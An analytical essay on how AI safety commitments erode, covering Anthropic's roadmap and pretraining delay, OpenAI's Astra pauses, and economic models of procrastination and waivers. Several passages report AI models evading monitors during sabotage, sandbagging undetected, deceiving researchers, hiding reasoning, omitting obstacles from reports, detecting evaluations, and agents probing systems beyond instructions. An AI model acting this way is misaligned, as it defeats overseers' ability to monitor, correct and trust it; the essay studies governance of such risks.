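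On the day it reported this, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centers to its broad security goal, which is due on July 1, 2027. It did not present the addition as a continuation of the prototype. Anyone tracking physical security would still need to check the broader goal, because work dropped from one goal can reappear under another with a later date.

The retirement of the constitution goal matters more, because alignment is one of the roadmap's four areas and it no longer has a dated goal. Anthropic said it would spend more time considering which alignment goals are most effective, but gave no date for finishing. It reported that it had done much of what the retired goal described, including using evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in all its recent safety assessments. It had also tested its arguments for alignment on deliberately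 misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It kept its promise to update the public constitution within 90 days.

The goal on data retention ended differently. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. The company promised an internal report on the problem and, within six weeks, either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. It finished the report three days early, and on May 5 it announced that it would not set a new goal, saying it had already begun a major project on the subject and did not think another deadline would help. Anthropic kept its promise, but it could have broken the second half only by publishing nothing. It worded its commitment on a framework for the pace of AI in the same way. By January 15, it will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided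 against one.

### How much the record can prove

The count of six goals met out of seven depends on the grader's standard. A stricter grader might require a stated completion date no later than the first target, with no acknowledged omission or change of aim. Only the data-retention report and the jailbreak search would pass. The choice of security projects and the policy proposals may well have been on time, but Anthropic did not record them as complete until one day and seven days after their target dates, respectively, and did not state when it had finished them.

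The jailbreak search is the most convincing success. Anthropic's automated system won 23 of its 24 comparisons outright, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. But the original goal included both chemical and biological weapons, and the reported comparison covered only biological weapons.

Seven cases is also a very small sample. If they were independent draws from a long series of such goals, six successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to over 99% for the underlying success rate. But Anthropic chose the goals, set the dates and graded the results, so the cases aren't independent draws. Four of the seven called mainly for a report, a choice, a set of proposals or an inventory, which are easier to deliver than a working safeguard. Most of the harder engineering goals are due in 2027.

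The record also can't show whether Anthropic would stop work over an unmet goal, because none of the twelve goals was a condition for a release. The closest thing to such a condition is Anthropic's expectation that it will have met most of them by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. That point may be close, since the company told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, although the two tests are worded differently. By December it had finished the jailbreak search and the policy proposals, and by its own account the security research. It had not finished the automated investigations or the central monitoring, and it had retired the constitution goal. If its systems reach that point this winter, Anthropic will have to decide whether it has met "most" of the goals.

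### What METR's review could detect

Outside review is the obvious remedy for self-grading. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic retired its alignment goal. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

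Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Its review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's argument had gaps, but weaker evidence that the models were safe.

METR's reason for agreeing also matters. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much damage weakens with each more capable model, even if nobody changes a rule or postpones a date. A company could publish the same finding of low risk every few months while the main reason for it gradually disappeared.

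METR has since gained closer access. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, lists it among Anthropic's embedded evaluators, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Embedding evaluators should make it harder for the company to overlook or withhold awkward evidence, but it won't by itself produce better tests for misalignment.

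### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's treatment of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest example of a company acting on a threshold it had written in advance. An earlier incident had already slowed the company down, which makes the case harder to interpret.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and examined each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to deploy.

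OpenAI's accounts of what caused the two-week pause differ slightly. Its August 18 statement discussed the pause in the context of both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. On September 1, OpenAI linked the pause to the incident alone, as did Fortune (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the start of the pause to July. OpenAI didn't reach its finding about Astra until the night of August 6, so that finding can't have started the pause.

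The next day, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The evaluations were preliminary, and OpenAI tightened its controls before confirming the result.

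According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The rule's text applied only until OpenAI had specified those safeguards. OpenAI described its new controls in the same announcement, so it could perhaps have argued that it had met the condition within a day. Instead, it paused each activity involving Astra until that activity complied with the controls. This was stricter than the text in one respect, because the controls had to be in place. Work that already complied could continue.

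Eleven days later, many of those activities were still on hold. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research as it moved work into the more secure environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also waiting while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

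OpenAI also described a small stopping rule, a condition set in advance for halting work. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that there is a danger.

The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Strong evidence that Astra had reached that level came from expert-led tests, in which it found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running it.

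The evidence for the second was more mixed. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time when OpenAI removed its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, starting with a small group of testers.

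OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI noted that it had found this mostly in tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the company had named monitoring as one of its three main safeguards, and monitoring had become less reliable with Astra.

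OpenAI may well have struck the right balance, but its framework includes no number that outsiders can judge 91.5% against. The company defined when it could go ahead much more loosely than when to slow down, which it defined fairly precisely.

### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

Three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, which Condon reported was its second halt in three months. On September 25, the company disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites, and it announced the halt within hours. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again.

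An incident prompted this halt, but the agents had acted in the summer and the halt came only after the public disclosure. OpenAI may have learned something alarming during its review, or it may have responded to the pressure it knew the disclosure would bring. The condition for restarting was also much vaguer than in August, when the company listed the controls that each activity had to meet. This time it required only that it be confident in its safeguards, which it did not specify.

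Within days, news organizations reported that OpenAI had also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explaining that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as a delay, but OpenAI's next Astra release, in November, was GPT-6.2 Astra.

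Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a working gate than the September training halt does. OpenAI tested the model, it did badly, and the release did not go ahead. The decision probably hurt the company, because people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But outsiders don't know whether staff set the passing standard before they saw the results. OpenAI had described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that it runs before its own employees may use models like Astra, and it is unclear whether the model failed that evaluation or a later one.

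In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. This suggests that, to be released, a new model needed to behave roughly as well as the one already on sale but did not have to be clearly better.

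The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, complicates the comparison. In passages that Zvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated and was better at evading monitors in some tests. A model that behaves well partly because it detects a test can match its predecessor's score while behaving worse in ordinary use. If that happened, the gate would have become easier to pass even though OpenAI kept the same standard.

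### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explained that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security. It needed to better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would have to steal to copy it. He added that there had been no safety incident, nor any credible concern that one had occurred.

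Anthropic was holding back work at three stages, though some coverage described this as a six-week delay to a release. It had delayed pretraining, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. Johnson reports that it had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. The pause in releases depends on better classifiers, so it may continue after pretraining begins.

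Delaying pretraining lets a company improve its security before there is a new model to steal, but outsiders can't easily verify the delay. They appear to have learned of the planned November start and its postponement at the same time, so they had no earlier public date for comparison. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that deception would be risky with such a public statement, because an employee would probably expose it.

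Other steps Anthropic took make it less likely that the delay was purely cosmetic. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in model development. These moves take staff away from capability work whether or not the training schedule really changed.

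The commercial effect of the delay is harder to estimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, especially as rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had circulated that weekend. But it does show that a public company can announce a delay for safety without an immediate fall in its share price. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair, since more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut and several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it.

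No published threshold required the delay. It came weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but Amodei did not cite this as the reason. He said the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Anthropic's leaders therefore chose the standard, will judge whether the company has met it, and can end the delay whenever they choose.

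Anthropic did adopt one precise rule at the same time. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. He called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer. Because the rule specifies a number of days, it will be easy to record whether any later change loosens or tightens it.

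### Thresholds, incidents and discretion

The table sorts the main cases by what caused each stop. The labels are approximate because a company can have more than one reason for a decision and may not disclose them all.

| What the company held back | What did the stopping | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models, from July | Incident | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
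| OpenAI: Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, August | Written threshold | Compliance with the controls, activity by activity |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run, August | Incident, threshold and discretion | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: training of its latest models, September | Incident | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failure to meet an internal standard | None announced; a later model followed |
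| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, by November | Discretion, after finding its classifiers inadequate | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next generation, November | Discretion | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

Only the second case resulted mainly from a threshold that the public could read beforehand. Even in that case, the July incident had already prompted OpenAI to start strengthening its research environments, so it might have restricted Astra anyway. The threshold clearly linked a test result to a consequence very quickly. OpenAI reached its finding one night and announced restrictions the next day, before it had settled whether the model was Critical. The written definition also gave outsiders a standard against which to compare the company's actions.

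In November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed a model by about six weeks. The delay is evidence against the view that the company would never hold back a model without a binding rule, but it doesn't show that dropping the rule was right. The old policy could have forced an open-ended pause, whereas Anthropic chose the length of this delay and can revise its terms. Nobody can know what the company would have done under the old commitment. It might have paused for longer, or it might have been slower to admit that it had met any threshold.

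These cases also come from a biased sample. A company has good reasons to announce that it held a model back, but few to announce that it considered a pause and released the model anyway. The public therefore can't count the times staff asked for a pause and executives refused, or tell from these cases which of the three triggers works most often.

Anthropic's security prototype, which no model had to wait for, slipped by 138 days. OpenAI took 27 days to get from its first warning about Astra to a release, and Anthropic planned to lose about 42 days before starting its next model. The tasks were very different, so the gap may mean nothing. But a company with an expensive model waiting has equally strong incentives to finish its safeguards quickly and to decide they are finished when they may not be.

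## Models of how small deferrals add up

The AI companies' record is too short to show why deferrals accumulate. Economists have instead made simple assumptions about how people decide and worked out what would follow. Such a model can show how little has to go wrong for a criterion to erode, and which remedies would help if the assumptions held.

### A cost that feels larger today

The economist George Akerlof spent a year in India, where a friend left him a box of clothes to mail to the United States. Mailing it would take about a day's work. In *Procrastination and Obedience*, Akerlof (1991) recalls that every morning for more than eight months he decided to send the box the next morning. He eventually put it in a shipment that another friend was taking home. He explains the delay by assuming that the effort of acting today is more vivid than the same effort on any later day.

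The same reasoning applies to a safety criterion that an organization must meet eventually while risky work continues. Let *c* be the cost of meeting the criterion and *d* the harm from each week without it. Someone who weighed all costs equally would act at once, because waiting leaves *c* unchanged and adds *d*. Now suppose that today's cost feels larger than it is by a fraction *k*. The decision-maker compares two options:

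- Acting today feels like (1 + *k*)*c*.
- Acting next week feels like *c* + *d*.

Deferral looks better whenever (1 + *k*)*c* > *c* + *d*, which simplifies to *kc* > *d*. Waiting two weeks looks worse than waiting one because it adds another *d*, so the decision-maker sincerely plans to act next week. When next week comes, acting that day again seems more burdensome than it is, and deferral looks better again.

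Suppose that meeting a criterion costs 100 (*c*), immediate costs feel 5% larger than they are (*k* = 0.05), and each week of delay adds 4 in harm (*d*). Acting today feels like 105 and acting next week like 104, so each deferral seems to save 5 and add 4 in harm. After 26 weeks, the harm from waiting has reached 104, more than the cost of meeting the criterion, and the organization still has to pay the 100. This happens even though the decision-maker never misjudges a cost by more than 5%.

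If the same person had to choose at the start between acting now and waiting 26 weeks, they would instead act now, because acting would still feel like 105 and waiting would feel like 204. They would also act now if the alternative were a two-week wait, which would feel like 108. The model therefore predicts that people will approve a long delay in weekly pieces that they would reject as a whole. A reviewer could counter this by refusing to consider any extension shorter than two weeks, or by attaching a small penalty to each one, which in this example would only need to exceed 1 per week.

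The model's result is sensitive to small changes in the bias, *k*. The decision-maker delays endlessly when *k* is 0.05 but would act immediately if it were 0.03. Real organizations are unlikely to be so finely balanced, which is a reason for caution in applying the model to them.

In Akerlof's own version, the task disappears at the end because he could send the box home for free when he left. If the same were true in the worked case, waiting the full 26 weeks would cost only 104, and a person to whom acting now feels like 105 would choose to wait even in a single decision. Waiting would still be a mistake, because the true cost of acting is 100, but larger steps would no longer correct it. An organization that might retire an unmet criterion gives its staff a similar reason to wait.

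The model also helps explain how a gate discourages deferral. If work can go ahead without the safeguard, *d* is only the risk from another week of exposure, and much of that risk may fall on outsiders whose interests the company doesn't fully count. If a gate makes the work wait, *d* also includes a week of lost revenue, and deferral quickly becomes unattractive. However, Akerlof's decision-maker can only act or wait, while a real company can also lower the standard, and an expensive gate increases the temptation to do that.

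### People who foresee their own deferrals

Akerlof's decision-maker believes every week that next week will be different. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, studied how much that belief matters. They describe the bias by multiplying all future costs and benefits by a number β below 1, which is equivalent to setting *k* at 1/β − 1. A 5% exaggeration of today's cost corresponds to a β of about 0.95. They compare "naifs", who don't expect to be biased in the future, with "sophisticates", who have the same bias and know it will persist.

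In the main example, someone has four Saturdays to write a report and must miss a film to do it. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is one half. A person without the bias writes the report on the first Saturday. The naif compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and waits. The naif waits again on the second Saturday (5 against 4) and the third (8 against 6.5), and then has to miss the best film. The sophisticate realizes on the second Saturday that waiting would lead to further delay and to missing the film worth 13. That feels like a loss of 6.5, so the sophisticate gives up the film worth 5 and writes the report.

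Foresight makes an even larger difference in the safety example. Suppose the organization must meet the criterion in week 26. One week before that deadline, a sophisticate would defer, because 104 is less than 105. Two weeks before it, the sophisticate would foresee that deferral, so waiting would mean a two-week delay, which feels worse than acting. By the same reasoning, the sophisticate would act whenever an even number of weeks remained, including at 26 weeks. With 27 weeks left, the sophisticate would defer once and lose a single week's harm of 4. The naif, with the same bias, would lose 104 over 26 weeks.

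O'Donoghue and Rabin proved a general version of this result for tasks with immediate costs and delayed rewards. If costs and rewards have an upper limit, a sophisticate's loss approaches zero as the bias shrinks, but a naif can lose up to twice the limit however small the bias, because the losses can accumulate over enough periods.

This creates a problem for commitment devices, which are arrangements that penalize or prevent going back on one's own earlier decision. Sophisticates may pay for one. Naifs see no need for it because they expect to behave well anyway, yet it would help them most when a task's burden is immediate. They may eventually learn from experience, but O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that this is easy. People often know that they are too optimistic about finishing projects and are still too optimistic about the current one. A log of past deferrals might help an organization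 apply the lesson, especially if a different manager made last month's decision.

Foresight can also do harm when the reward comes immediately and the cost comes later, because the danger then is acting too soon. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a person with the same β of one half who can see only one of the four films. The naif waits until the third, worth 8. The sophisticate expects to give in on the third Saturday, therefore expects to give in on the second, and so sees the mediocre film on the first. A company holding back a profitable model could similarly reason that if it is going to give in next month, it may as well release the model now. Telling such a company that its resolve will fail could make it release the model sooner, unless it has some way to bind its later decisions.

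### Comparison with the last accepted version

Erosion doesn't require a biased decision-maker. It can also result from a review rule that compares each proposal with the wrong version.

Suppose a reviewer blocks any change that weakens a safeguard by more than 5% from the previous version, and staff propose a series of 4% cuts. Every cut passes. Each one applies to what remains, so after *n* cuts the safeguard has 0.96ⁿ of its original strength.

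| Number of cuts | Loss from the previous version | Strength left | Loss from the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| 17 | 4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Ten cuts leave about 66% of the original protection. A reviewer who measured the same 5% limit from the original baseline would block the second cut. A stricter limit would only slow the decline if reviewers still compared each change with the previous version. With cuts of 1%, the safeguard would lose half its strength after 69 changes instead of 17.

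Measurement error leads to the same problem. If tests can't detect a difference smaller than 5%, a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will miss every cut below that size. Ten such cuts can add up to a loss of a third, which a comparison with the first version would reveal.

People may also compare each new version with the last accepted one even when no rule tells them to. In the second half of his lecture, Akerlof assumes that people find it uncomfortable to disobey and that they mainly notice how far an action departs from the previous one. Under these assumptions, a leader who chooses small enough steps can get people to do things they would have refused at the start.

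The arithmetic assumes that someone can measure a safeguard's strength on a single scale and that nobody strengthens it along the way. Neither assumption is usually true of a safety framework. The original baseline can also be bad, so a strict limit on cumulative change would sometimes block an improvement that looks like a cut. A reasonable design would let the organization exceed the limit only after someone approved the whole change since the first version.

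### Firms that use each other as the baseline

Two competing firms can produce the same compounding even if neither ever lets its standard fall far below the other's. Suppose both start with a risk of 100, and each accepts being 4% riskier than its rival. The first firm moves to 104, and the second then moves to 108.2, 4% above that. After ten moves, five by each firm, the firm that moved last has a risk of 148. After 18 moves, the risk has more than doubled. At every step, the firm that moved could truthfully say it was only 4% riskier than its competitor.

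Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in the GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The brief describes two ways standards could fall. In a "race to the bottom", one firm lowers its safeguards and the others quickly follow. In the "boiling frog" case, each firm makes a small change that looks justified on its own, and nobody is responsible for tracking the combined effect.

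OpenAI's competitor clause, which requires the company to stay more protective than its rival, would stop the two-firm spiral if both firms adopted it and judged each other accurately. The less protective firm could never use the clause, so it couldn't start the next round. But a third firm without such a clause could still lead both to weaken their safeguards.

Judging a rival's safeguards accurately is difficult because firms keep some of them confidential, and testing a rival's model may not reveal all the precautions its developer took. Williams and colleagues also point out that competitive pressure may lead a firm to underestimate its rivals' safeguards. A firm that wanted only to match its rival, but underestimated the rival's safeguards by 4%, would cut its own by 4%. If the two firms took turns making this mistake, ten rounds would again leave about 66% of the original protection,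 even though neither intended to be less careful than the other.

Even perfect matching can increase total risk. If a terrorist is seeking help with a weapon, matching is harmless only if the terrorist knows about the rival's weaker model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people exposed. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% risk and together roughly double the probability. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 1.99% for two such models and about 9.6% for ten, although the tenth firm would add less than one percentage point.

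Competition also raises *c* in Akerlof's model. A firm that stops to meet a criterion pays for the safeguard and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't stop. With *k* at 0.05 and *d* at 4, the decision-maker defers whenever *c* exceeds 80, so it would immediately meet a criterion that costs 70. If competition adds 30 to that cost, it will defer week after week, even though the bias and the danger haven't changed. The rival's conduct may also make *d* look smaller, since the firm can tell itself that the world is already exposed to the danger.

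However, Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff and put a firm ahead of future regulation, which would lower the net cost of meeting a criterion. The prediction for commitment design is that a promise is easier to keep when several competitors make it together than when one makes it alone, as long as they can check on each other.

### When waiting is right

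All of this assumes that the task will be just as burdensome next week. Bisin and Hyndman (2019) stress that delay can be the best strategy when that burden changes over time. Psychologists usually reserve the word "procrastination" for delay that is needless and counterproductive.

Suppose a safeguard costs 100 today, but there is a 50% chance that a test finishing next week will show that a version costing 60 works just as well. Waiting a week causes harm valued at 4, and the safeguard then costs 80 on average, for a total of 84. An unbiased decision-maker should therefore wait. Since the possible saving is 40, waiting a week makes sense whenever the chance of that test result is above 10%.

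A good reason to defer can recur, so a long series of deferrals doesn't prove bad judgment. If each week brought an independent 20% chance of the cheaper version, it would be right to defer every week until it arrived. But at those odds, ten weeks in a row without success would happen only about 11% of the time, so by then a reviewer should suspect that the estimate was too optimistic. The log of deferrals can help reviewers check this if it records what the organization expected to learn and by when.

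Ordinary impatience is a less convincing explanation for long delays. In *Read This Paper Later*, Carolyn Fischer modeled a fully rational person who prefers to work later. The model reproduces some familiar patterns of procrastination, but it produces serious delay only if the person is extremely impatient or extremely willing to shift effort over time. A fully rational model also can't explain why people regret putting things off.

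### Rules that stop looking best

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a reason for binding rules that does not depend on bias or ignorance. They called a policy "consistent" if the choice in each period is the best one available, given what has already happened and that later choices will be made the same way. They proved that such a policy can lead to a worse result than a fixed rule, because other people act on their expectations of what the decision-maker will do.

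Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once people have built houses, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this protection, so they build. Each government decision is sensible at the time, but the country ends up with the houses and the cost of the levees, both of which a law against building would have prevented.

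Waivers can create the same trap. Suppose a release depends on safeguards from many teams inside a company. Preparing the safeguards on time costs 10 in total, and teams will do this only if they expect to be blamed for delaying a release. The invented figures below are the company's remaining costs on release day, including expected harm.

| | Teams have prepared | Teams have not prepared |
|---|---|---|
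| Hold the model until it meets the criterion | 8 | 100 |
| Release it under a waiver | 3 | 60 |
| Saving from the waiver | 5 | 40 |

A waiver costs less in both columns, so leaders who choose the best option on release day will always grant one. The teams foresee this and don't prepare, and the company loses 60. If the leaders couldn't grant waivers, the teams would prepare, and the total cost would be 18. More careful analysis on release day wouldn't help, because the leaders' analysis was already correct.

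The crucial assumption is that people's earlier decisions depend on what they expect later. If teams would prepare whether or not they expected a deferral, leaders could safely decide each case on its merits. But Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people can partly predict later decisions, and staff who have seen several waivers can probably guess what will happen next time.

Binding rules can be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that specify in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. A company could, for example, list the emergencies that justify a waiver, although it couldn't list them all.

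### Escape clauses with a price

An escape clause is a written provision for setting a commitment aside in specified circumstances, usually with a penalty for using it. It can cover emergencies that nobody listed. In Susanne Lohmann's model, a government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than the government does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker can be strict. In an extreme crisis dismissal would be worth it, so the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed. The government gets low average inflation, but the banker does somewhat too little to help in moderate downturns.

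This works only if the cost is fixed. If using the clause costs 20, a decision-maker won't use it to save 5 but will use it to save 50. A cost of, say, 10% of the saving would never deter anyone. A fixed cost therefore predicts a few large departures from the rule instead of the many small ones that produce erosion. But the cost must apply each time. Once leaders have incurred it for an open-ended waiver, each further week adds no cost, and Akerlof's comparison of 105 with 104 applies again.

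Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that promise to hold their currency at a fixed exchange rate but can change the rate in a crisis. He identified a further condition for policymakers to use this escape clause only when they should, which is that the cost of using it must fall on them personally. A cost to society as a whole isn't enough. Obstfeld's example is a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget, so that the policymaker loses money and the public doesn't.

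Second, people must expect the policymaker to use the clause sparingly. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages in advance. Holding the exchange rate then causes more unemployment, which makes devaluation more attractive. The same clause at the same cost can therefore lead to a good outcome or to one much worse than under a permanently fixed rate. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1996), a later version of the paper, adds in its abstract that a switch between such outcomes can be as sudden as a speculative attack on a currency.

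The waiver example has the same property. Suppose each waiver costs the leaders 20 personally, and they otherwise want to keep the company's costs low. If most teams expect no waiver, they prepare. A waiver would then save the company only 5, so the leaders refuse it. If most teams expect a waiver, they don't prepare. A waiver would then save 40, so the leaders grant it. In each case, the teams' expectation is correct. No single team can change the result, because the saving depends on what the other teams do.

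A personal cost above 40 would remove the bad outcome, but leaders would then also refuse a waiver that would save the company 35 in a real emergency. The designer has to accept either some harmful rigidity or the risk that expectations collapse. A company's early waivers may matter more than their direct effects suggest, because staff learn from them which outcome to expect.

### A minimum with freedom above it

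Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how much choice a person should leave to a future self who will be better informed but more tempted. In their model, someone plans how much to save. Later, that person learns how urgently they need money, but gives too much weight to spending now. Nobody else can observe how urgent the need is. Removing all choice would prevent the person from using the new information, but leaving every option open would allow overspending.

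They proved that the best arrangement always requires the same amount of saving from everyone whose need is above a certain level. This is because people who claim the greatest need would, if allowed, spend more than the original planner would approve of even if their claims were true, so giving them freedom has no value to the planner. Under a further condition on how needs are distributed, the best arrangement is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it.

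How much freedom is worth keeping depends on the size of the bias compared with real differences in need. Amador and colleagues found that when there are only two possible levels of need, it is worth letting people respond to them if the urgent need is at least 1/β times as pressing as the ordinary one. The urgent need must be only 5% more pressing with the 5% bias from the earlier example, but twice as pressing when β is one half. A company should therefore have considerable discretion if its judgment is good, but little if it strongly favors immediate release.

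The paper applies the same reasoning to government spending caps. The natural counterpart for a safety criterion is a limit on total deferral. Suppose a team could use up to four weeks of delay in total, whenever it liked. The naif in Akerlof's model would use all four and cause 16 in harm instead of 104. A team with a good reason to wait could use them to learn something.

The model has only two periods, and its main version assumes that needs have an upper limit. A company may face pressure for much longer, for example from a rival that stays close behind. Halac and Yared extended the analysis to governments whose circumstances persist from one period to the next. Without the upper limit, a minimum with no exceptions is harder to defend, because an emergency could be far worse than the rule's designers considered.

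That seems to conflict with Lohmann's case for an escape clause, but much depends on what outsiders can verify. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outside party could confirm the need, a contract could specify the right response to each situation, without trading off commitment against flexibility. An auditor can confirm that a data center flooded or a court ordered a delay, so a company can safely write exceptions for such events. It is much harder to confirm that a competitor is about to release a dangerous model, so any company that wanted to use an exception for that could do so.

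## Experiments on persistence and gradual loosening

The models of deferral assume that today's burden feels too large, that reviewers compare each change with the previous one, or that firms copy their rivals. Experimenters have tested several related ideas, mostly on volunteers who make a short series of decisions in a single session. The largest group of experiments is about escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing.

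### Responsibility for a failing investment

Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, published the founding experiment in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some first chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should receive $10 million. Others learned that another financial officer had already made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of invented results, in which the funded division either returned to profit or declined further while the other division did the opposite. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

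Staw measured commitment by how much of the new money people gave to the division that had received the first $10 million. People who had personally chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most, about $13 million. He concluded that people put more money into a failing choice to justify having made it. If the same is true of safety criteria, the manager who approved the first extension is the wrong person to decide whether to grant another.

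The result has not held up well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, a preregistered study with 400 online participants and nearly the same materials. The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants allocated to the division funded first.

| Later results of that division | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
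|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

In the replication, personal responsibility made about as much difference as it had in Staw's 1976 study, but the effect of bad results was reversed. Participants gave more to a recovering division than to a declining one. Staw had also found that responsibility mattered most after a failure, whereas in the replication it added $1.4 million after bad results and $2.5 million after good ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants who had backed the failing division gave most of the new money to the other one, so they were slow to give up on their choice but did not increase their commitment to it.

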